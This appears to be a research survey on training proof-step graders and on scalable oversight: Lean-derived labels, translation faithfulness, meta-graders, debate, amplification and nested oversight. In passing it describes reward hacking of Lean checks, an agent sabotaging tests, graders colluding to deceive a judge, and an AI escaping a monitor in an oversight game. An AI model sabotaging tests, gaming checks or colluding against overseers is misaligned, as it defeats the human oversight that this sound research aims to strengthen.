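Lean's approvals were much more reliable than its rejections. Claude Opus 5 judged 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 labeled "correct", but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled "incorrect". A Lean line can fail even when the sentence beside it is true. One proof correctly states that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but its Lean line named the library's version of this fact in a form the library didn't accept.

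In a second audit, the judge read 30 failing steps for each of several failure types. It found 23 to 28 of the 30 sound for each of the four coding types, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was one of these. That left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels. They kept proofs with mathematical failures, although the judge found 13 of 30 steps sound for each of the two largest mathematical types. If the other mathematical types are similar, about 1,850 of the 4,264 flawed proofs have their first error label on a sound step. The true number may be lower, because the judge could have missed errors that Lean caught. These false alarms don't depend on final answers, and they tend to make a grader too strict, whereas outcome bias makes it too lenient.

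### Training a grader that never sees Lean

The main grader, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, reads only the theorem and the prose. It writes an analysis, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Reinforcement learning then rewards it with

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. On a flawed proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the share of correct steps that the grader passes, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. On a sound proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 only if the grader passes every step. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong and the grader rejects only the last. Then $R_{\text{step}} = 1 \times 0.5$, and the reward is $0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65$. A grader that passed every step of this proof would get a reward of 0.

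The grader is still rewarded for matching a label. It earns reward by predicting where a hidden Lean line failed, even if the sentence is sound, and it can also earn reward by spotting giveaways in the prose. The researchers removed flawed proofs whose failing step admits its error in phrases such as "does not follow", but one remaining training example calls its own failing step "the weak point of this attempted construction", and a grader could learn to look for such admissions.

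The table compares graders that started from the same model and had 500 updates each, apart from the untrained model in the first column. LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 proofs from the same pipeline as the training data. PRMBench tests for particular kinds of error, and IMO-GradingBench contains olympiad-level proofs that people graded.

| Test | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels |
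|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, all steps labeled correctly | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, verdict on the whole solution | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench, first error | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench, verdict on the whole proof | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

Lean labels did best on four tests but barely helped on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that a difference in conventions explains most of the ProcessBench result. Their labels treat any step without adequate justification as an error, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

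The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label source from the effect of the training text. PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs, so training on LeanPRM exposes a grader to more of the kind of text found in Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. Training another grader on the same proofs with an AI judge's labels would separate the two effects, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't do this.

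The practical gain so far is small. When the grader picked one of 16 olympiad-level proofs, its pick was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the grader trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice. Neither this project nor that of Kamoi and colleagues trained a policy on its grader's scores, so nobody knows how well these graders would hold up if a policy learned to exploit their mistakes.

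### What a translation can change

LeanPRM has one model write the prose and the Lean code together. If a person or a policy has already written a solution, a model must translate it into formal language, and Lean checks only the translation.

The step "Since $3^x = 5$, it follows that $3^{x+2} = 51$" is false, because $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 5 = 45$. Two formal translations of it differ in a single detail.

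| | Formal statement | What a prover finds |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | For every real number $x$, if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$ | False, since $x \approx 1.46$ is a counterexample |
| Unfaithful | For every natural number $x$, if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$ | True |

No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the second statement has no counterexample and is vacuously true. Lean's results are correct for both statements, but the second translation gives the false step the label "correct".

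Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found the translation model Kimina making this change to a similar step. They altered steps from ProcessBench to make them false, then checked whether a prover could still prove the translations. If it could, they called the translation a *silent correction*. All four models fine-tuned for translation made silent corrections often, and those better at translating correct steps made more of them. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made far fewer.

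Translation can also make a true statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The formal version is false if it omits the condition that the set isn't empty.

Letting a translator revise its work until Lean accepts it can make silent corrections more likely. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a system that checks students' proofs. They note that automatic translation usually aims at code that compiles for a given theorem, and warn that silently repairing a flawed argument would keep students from seeing whether the system had understood their reasoning. If the translation supplied step labels, the same repair would label a false step "correct". *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often translations of whole statements compile without being faithful. Lean accepted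 87.2% of one agent's translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. The judges sometimes reject faithful translations, so the real gap may be smaller. Lean's feedback produced most of the agent's gain in translations that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the faithfulness test.

Cornish and colleagues also imagine a translator that writes $0 = 0$ for every valid step and $0 = 1$ for every invalid one. It would pass their test perfectly, but it would have to judge each step before translating it, so it would be a learned grader with a proof checker attached.

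How much a mistranslation harms a grader depends on what the grader reads. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, the formal version of a word problem sets Simon's age in 2010 equal to his current age plus 2010 − 2022 + 2005. Isabelle accepts a step that adds these roughly 2,000 years to his age, because the step follows from the premise. Their grader reads the same absurd premise, so the label is still correct for the text it grades. LeanPRM's grader reads only the prose, so a mismatch between prose and code would give it a wrong label. The pipeline still relies on a learned judge, because a language model has to catch such mismatches.

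### Contracts instead of a grader

Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proposes doing without a learned step grader for tasks such as writing code and using software tools. A search program builds a larger program from ten kinds of small component, six of which contain a language model. Each component has a *contract*, a declared condition its output must satisfy. For example, the contract for a component that orders tasks requires the output to contain the same tasks as the input, with each task placed after those it depends on.

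Ordinary code can check that contract completely, but a language model decides which tasks depend on which. If the model gets the dependencies wrong, an order that follows them still satisfies the contract. Bhat acknowledges this limit, saying that contracts on learned components can catch some bad outputs but don't prove that the rest are right. Another learned component first turns the raw text into structured data, and no later contract can detect its mistakes.

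The method still depends on final results. The search ranks candidate programs by how closely their final outputs match known answers, or by how many tests their code passes. A candidate that does better at an intermediate stage ranks below one with a better final result. When Bhat removed the scoring and drew programs at random under the same type constraints, median accuracy fell from 65.6% to 17.5%. Much of the benefit seems to come from scoring candidates by outcome. Bhat compared the method with models trained by reinforcement learning, but not with learned step graders, so the results don't show whether contracts work better than a grader.

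### Valid steps that don't help

A checker needs rules that a program can apply. Guo and colleagues mention that researchers have translated some reasoning in tax, law and medicine into checkable form. A checker could confirm that a tax rule applies to the recorded facts, but not that the facts are true. Bhat makes no claim about summaries or open-ended writing, whose quality is a matter of judgment. A checker also can't label much of an agent's work, because a step like "search the company's website next" is neither true nor false.

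Even in mathematics, a valid step can be useless. One LeanPRM theorem states that, for every $k \ge 2$ and every bound $N$, some number $n > N$ divides the sum of the $k$-th powers of its own divisors. An attempted proof proposes $n = 1$. The attempt can't succeed after that, since 1 doesn't exceed every $N$, but Lean accepts the step and rejects the proof only two steps later, when it has to establish that $1 > N$. A value function would drop to about 0 as soon as the policy proposed $n = 1$. But it would stay close to 1 after Tyrion's false line, which a checker with a faithful translation would reject.

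A policy rewarded only for valid steps could therefore write true statements that don't help prove the theorem, so the developer would have to reward finished proofs as well. If the policy writes in Lean, this outcome reward is much safer than one based on a final answer, because Lean accepts a complete proof only if every step holds. The developer must still make sure that the proof is complete and proves the intended theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automated system in which an empty file passed Lean's check. A new safeguard stopped that, but then a file with a placeholder definition passed. After another safeguard stopped that too, a file that omitted the theorem passed.

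True statements can also be part of a harmful plan. An agent about to sabotage a program's tests might write, "After this change, every program will pass." A checker could prove that statement, and a grader trained on the checker's labels would probably approve it. A developer could add a rule against changing the tests, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

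## Does a grader of graders end the regress?

Every learned grader needs a training signal. If another learned model supplies it, we have to ask what that model's training passed on to the grader, and then ask the same about whatever trained that model. This regress ends only at a signal that no model in the chain had to learn, such as a person's judgment, a known final answer or the rules of a proof checker. A *meta-grader*, a model that grades another grader's judgments, adds one more model to the chain. It can still help if people can train it more reliably than the grader below it, or if the two models make different mistakes.

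### A meta-grader for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of this kind, which DeepSeek built to train a policy that writes proofs. DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had a language model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to list a proof's faults and score it. The reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the grader's, provided the output had the right format. The grader scores whole proofs, but it has to find faulty steps to write its list.

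This reward doesn't depend on whether the listed faults are real. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its seventh step divides by a quantity that can be zero. A grader that objects instead to the third step, which is sound, and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward. A grader that can tell a proof is weak but can't locate the fault can invent one without losing any reward.

To close this gap, experts rated the quality of the grader's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning trained a meta-grader to predict their ratings. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-grader's rating. For a proof that deserves 0, an accurate meta-grader would produce these rewards:

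| The grader's analysis | Reward for the score | Meta-grader's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real fault, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists the real fault and an invented one, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds no fault, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-grader's instructions, which require it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta-grader looks only for false alarms. The grader loses its reward when it misses errors because an expert has scored the proof.

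On held-out proofs, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-grader both measured that quality and supplied the reward, so the number would also have risen if the grader had learned to exploit the meta-grader's mistakes. Shao and colleagues give no expert ratings of the analyses before and after training.

The evidence for the system as a whole is better. Experts checked its best proofs and found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120. The grading was therefore good enough to train a very strong policy, but without a comparison run that omits the meta-grader, we can't tell how much the meta-grader contributed.

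### What trained the meta-grader?

In the first rounds, experts scored the proofs and rated the analyses, so both levels of grading rested on human judgment. Rating the analyses was a sensible use of experts, since checking a fault that somebody has already named takes less work than searching a proof for one.

As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to label, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. For each new proof, the grader writes several independent analyses. If an analysis reports faults, the meta-grader assesses it several times, and the analysis counts only if most of those assessments confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If the meta-grader confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure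 replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

Repetition helps with errors that the grader sometimes catches. If one analysis finds an error 30% of the time and one confirmed report is enough, eight independent analyses miss it $0.7^8 \approx 6\%$ of the time. But more analyses don't help with errors that the grader never finds. A proof with such an error gets the label 1, and the next round of training rewards the grader for approving it. For these errors, the chain no longer ends in people, because the grader supplies its own labels.

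The policy can pick up the same blind spots, because admitting a flaw in its proof raises its reward only if the grader catches the flaw. The policy has to assess its own proof, and 76% of its reward comes from the grader's score for the proof and 24% from the quality of the self-assessment. If the grader gives a flawed proof 0, the policy gets up to 0.24 for also scoring it 0 and nothing for scoring it as perfect. If the grader misses the flaw, the policy gets 0.76 for scoring the proof 0 and up to 1 for scoring it as perfect.

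A second case shows how much a meta-grader can depend on fresh human input. Wang and colleagues, whose judges compare two responses, also prompted a language model to decide directly whether a judge's criticism was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of their 49 test examples without a human criticism for reference, and on 92% with one. GPT-5 mini was right on 49% without one and 86% with one. The figures are rough because there were so few examples, but the human criticism seems to have contributed more than the extra layer of judging.

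Wang and colleagues then trained a meta-grader to estimate this human-based score for examples without human criticism. The meta-grader's accuracy gradually fell as training changed the judge's criticisms. It stayed accurate only when they kept updating it on the judge's new criticisms of examples that people had also criticized, so labeling once at the top of the chain wasn't enough in this case.

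### Does judging get easier at each level?

One hope is that each level has an easier job than the one below, until a person can do the last job unaided. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turns this into a procedure called *recursive reward modeling*. People first train a simple assistant by judging its work themselves. That assistant then helps them judge the work of a more capable model, which helps them judge the next, and so on. To train a model that writes novels, for instance, people could use assistants for simpler tasks, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and following how the characters develop.

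The procedure assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. It also requires people to divide the evaluation without leaving anything out, because training may push any unchecked aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether mistakes grow or shrink from one level to the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the ideal result as a tree of people consulting models, and calls it "a very open question" whether that tree is aligned.

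The 2018 proposal supports its assumption with an analogy to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. A fault in a proof is often hard to find but easy to check once a grader reports it. For example, a meta-grader can check the claim "Step 7 divides by $x-2$, and $x$ may be 2" without reading the rest of the proof.

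A meta-grader has less to check when a grader reports a fault than when it reports none. To check a claim that a proof has no faults, the meta-grader has to search the whole proof again, which is almost the same task the first grader had. DeepSeek's meta-grader only checks reported faults. For a step grader trained on final answers, it matters more to check for missed faults, because such a grader typically fails by approving a false step that leaves the answer right.

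Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at higher levels of critique. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions. At the lowest level, a person answered the question directly. At the next level, a person wrote a critique, which meant reading two answers with their reasoning and then giving a final answer. At the level above that, a person also read two of these critiques before answering, and so on. Higher levels use more people's work, so the researchers compared each one with a majority vote that took about the same total effort.

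| People judging people, high-school mathematics | One person's accuracy | Majority vote, equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| One level higher | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Accuracy rises at every level, but most of the rise in the middle column comes from the extra effort. With equal effort, the top level beats the one below it by 2.6 points, or fewer than two of the 64 questions. On English reading, the top level leads the next-best vote by 3.9 points.

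The results were less clear when people judged AI models on questions that the models answered better than the people did. The four tests covered mathematics and English, each with a small and a large Qwen model. People were right 56% to 70% of the time when they read the models' answers and the models' critiques of those answers, compared with 34% to 44% when they answered alone. When they also read the models' critiques of those critiques, their accuracy fell in three tests and rose in the fourth.

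When AI models judged one another, extra levels of critique added little, mainly because the judges' accuracy depended on whether the two inputs they read were right. On MATH problems that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, its answers were right 31.7% of the time, and its judgments at the highest level were right 35.9% of the time. When both inputs were right, Qwen's judgments were right at least 97% of the time. When only one was right, they were right 52% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. When both were wrong, they were right less than 2% of the time at every level. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, recovered from two wrong inputs 13.6% of the time at the first level of critique and 2.7% at the third.

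These models mostly passed on whatever their inputs agreed on. Such a chain can settle some disagreements, but it can't correct an error that every grader below has made. However, the tests scored final answers, and the models had no special training in critique, so a trained meta-grader might do better.

### Building the overseer from trusted copies

*Amplification* tries to build every overseer from a model that people already trust. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose that a person answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to several copies of the current model, and combining the replies. The team is slower than a single copy but can answer harder questions. The model then learns to give the team's answer directly, and the person works with copies of this improved model in the next round.

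People who trust the current model and combine its answers well have reason to trust the team they form with copies of it. They can also trust the next model if training reproduces the team's judgment faithfully. To judge a proof that swaps the order of two infinite sums, for example, a person could ask one copy what condition the swap requires and another whether the condition holds here. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how the person splits the question and combines the replies, not from an outside score, so outcome optimization has no obvious way to affect it.

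All of this assumes that a person can split the task. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes this as safely dividing a complex task into smaller problems that weak AIs can solve independently, and warns that having people do the splitting is hard to scale to complex tasks. Some faults in a proof are also not in any single step. If a proof omits a case, copies of a model that each check one step may all correctly report that their step is fine. The copies also share the model's consistent mistakes.

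Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested their method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labeled answers. But a program split the questions in place of a person, and it always split them correctly. The researchers point out that the experiments therefore can't show whether people can split real tasks well enough.

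*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a related arrangement with 416 human raters, on tasks such as detecting lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, a Gemini model split each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. With this help, the majority answer of three raters was right on 64.5% of questions, compared with 62.5% without it.

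The small gain hid a loss on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, where human judgment mattered most. Raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those questions and rose by 11.5 points on the ones Gemini got right. On one set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison is observational, and in amplification the person would split the question. But if people tend to accept the parts that a model supplies, the person at the top of the chain contributes less independent judgment than the argument assumes.

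### Setting models against each other

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. One might defend the proof with the swapped sums while the other attacks it. The attacker can win by naming the condition that fails, even if the judge would never have thought of it. The judge then only has to assess a specific objection, which makes the next level's task easier.

The argument assumes that true arguments are easier to make convincing than false ones, that the attacker can find the error, and that the two models don't cooperate against the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents debate as more promising than controlling how models generalize from weak labels, mainly because of debate's theoretical properties.

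The usual baseline in experiments is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A meta-grader that reads only one grader's analysis is in a similar position. The evidence for debate is mixed, however. Wen, Lou and colleagues cite a study that tested debate on a wider range of reasoning tasks and found limited benefits.

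In a *prover-verifier game*, a prover writes solutions, some of them deliberately wrong but convincing, and a verifier learns to tell which are right. The verifier therefore trains on exactly the errors that would have fooled it. But someone or something must still decide which solutions are wrong. If a program does so by checking final answers, the verifier learns to accept solutions like Tyrion's, and the game only uses the outcome labels more efficiently. Debate has the same dependence, because a judge decides who wins. A human judge ends the regress, but if the judge is a trained model, we still have to ask what trained it.

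To study how a judge's ability matters, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of language models debate for three rounds while other models judged, then rated the models in each role from the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but had no clear advantage as debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role. The debaters followed prompts and had no training in how to win debates. Engels and colleagues also assume that both debaters argue in earnest, and acknowledge that advanced models might collaborate to deceive the judge.

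### How errors add up across levels

The case against long chains is simple. Suppose an overseer at each of five levels is right 95% of the time, that failures are independent, and that every level must be right. The whole chain then works only

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. To make the chain 99% reliable, each level would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

More levels can still be better, because each overseer then has to judge a model only slightly more capable than itself. Engels and colleagues model this trade-off as *nested oversight*. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They measure skill in Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

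$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the winning chances at each level.

Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight each rise one point for every point of general ability. The result then depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading when the overseer and the model it oversees are equally capable.

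| Number of levels | Equally capable models evenly matched | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 47.9% |

If judging is as hard as producing, every extra level makes the results worse. If judging is easier, a second level helps, but extending the chain to five levels loses that gain. A chain of graders therefore relies on the hope that judging is easier than producing, both for each level to work and for the chain to beat a single level.

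Engels and colleagues applied the model to four games, using the ratings they had measured and the best number of levels for each. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a game about finding malicious behavior hidden in code, and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from a monitor. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the predicted success rates were:

| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
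|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Escape simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest predicted success rate, but a judge picking a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so the model predicts almost no benefit from the judge's skill. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win.

These are extrapolations from single rounds of oversight between prompted models, and no model in the experiments trained or graded the next. In a real chain, a mistaken overseer might train a mistaken successor, which would lower the reliability of later levels below the assumed 95%. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between levels could also reduce the chain's failures. For example, if all five levels failed on the same cases, the chain would work 95% of the time, because later levels would add no new failures.

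### A grader with no stake in the results

The last proposal removes the grader's incentive to steer the policy by making the grader's reward independent of everything its grades bring about. If the reward depended on what the policy later achieved, the grader could increase that reward by steering the policy towards whatever counted as success. It might give high marks to false steps that lead to right answers, or train the policy to write solutions that are easy to grade. The proposal extends the idea behind MONA from the policy to the grader.

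The reward for DeepSeek's grader depends on the format, how close its score is to the label, and the meta-grader's rating. It has no term for whether the policy improves. As long as experts supply the labels, the grader can't gain by influencing the policy.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the labels are sound, because even a grader that isn't rewarded for the results will learn to pass false steps if they are labeled correct. The second is that the grader's verdicts don't help determine its later labels. DeepSeek's last two rounds break that condition, since the grader's own analyses help decide how the next proofs are labeled. As with other graders that help relabel their own data, the main risk is that the grader's mistakes enter its labels and are reinforced by training, not that it steers its labels on purpose.

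DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a grader with this kind of reward can be accurate, but it doesn't test whether the reward prevents steering. The MONA experiments don't test this either, because they studied policies rather than graders. To test it, researchers would have to train one grader on fixed expert labels and another on the policy's later success, then compare which false steps each one approves. Even a favorable result would end only part of the regress. The reward would remove an incentive for bad grades, but other grading errors would still pass from level to level.

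### Graders that fail together

A checker can improve on a grader a great deal if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of steps and a meta-grader catches 80% of those mistakes. Only 2% of steps remain wrong. But a developer who has measured the meta-grader's accuracy on steps in general doesn't know that it will catch 80% of this grader's mistakes. The earlier formula for two checks with equal error rates extends to a grader that errs on a share $p$ of steps and a meta-grader that errs on a share $q$. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

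$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

Shi and colleagues provide some realistic values for $\rho$. Errors by Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while errors by people and a model had a correlation of 0.41. With $p = 10\%$ and $q = 20\%$, the difference is large:

| Correlation of errors | Steps that both misjudge |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.0% |
| 0.41 (a person and a model) | 6.9% |
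| 0.60 (two models) | 9.2% |

At a correlation of 0.60, the meta-grader catches less than a tenth of the grader's mistakes, although it judges 80% of all steps correctly. The measured correlations come from other tasks, on which both people and models erred about a third of the time, so they may not hold for mathematical steps. But Sonnet and Gemini come from different developers, while at DeepSeek the policy starts each round from the grader's weights, and from the second round the grader starts from a model that combines the skills of both. The same grader also learns to do the meta-grading. The errors of models this closely related could well be more strongly correlated.

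Graders may fail together because they started from the same base model, learned from the same labels or read the same misleading argument. If each has learned that trainers approve any step that leads to the right answer, a meta-grader will not mark the grader below it wrong for passing such a step. Graders could also fail together on purpose, if training made them all seek high scores and each expected the others to approve. None of the experiments here shows this, but shared mistakes alone are enough to defeat the check.

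Training a policy on the scores can also lead it to produce more of the false steps that both graders miss. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

Using graders that make different mistakes helps only if something can tell which of them is right, and that is itself a grading task, so the regress continues. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. Always knowing whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have raised this to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 ways of setting up an automatic choice, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even with the best rule for each setup, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

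Help from a model can also make people's errors more like the model's. In another condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help), but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A developer who checks only the overall accuracy of a meta-grader, human or AI, would miss such a change. Its accuracy on the steps that the grader below it got wrong is more informative.
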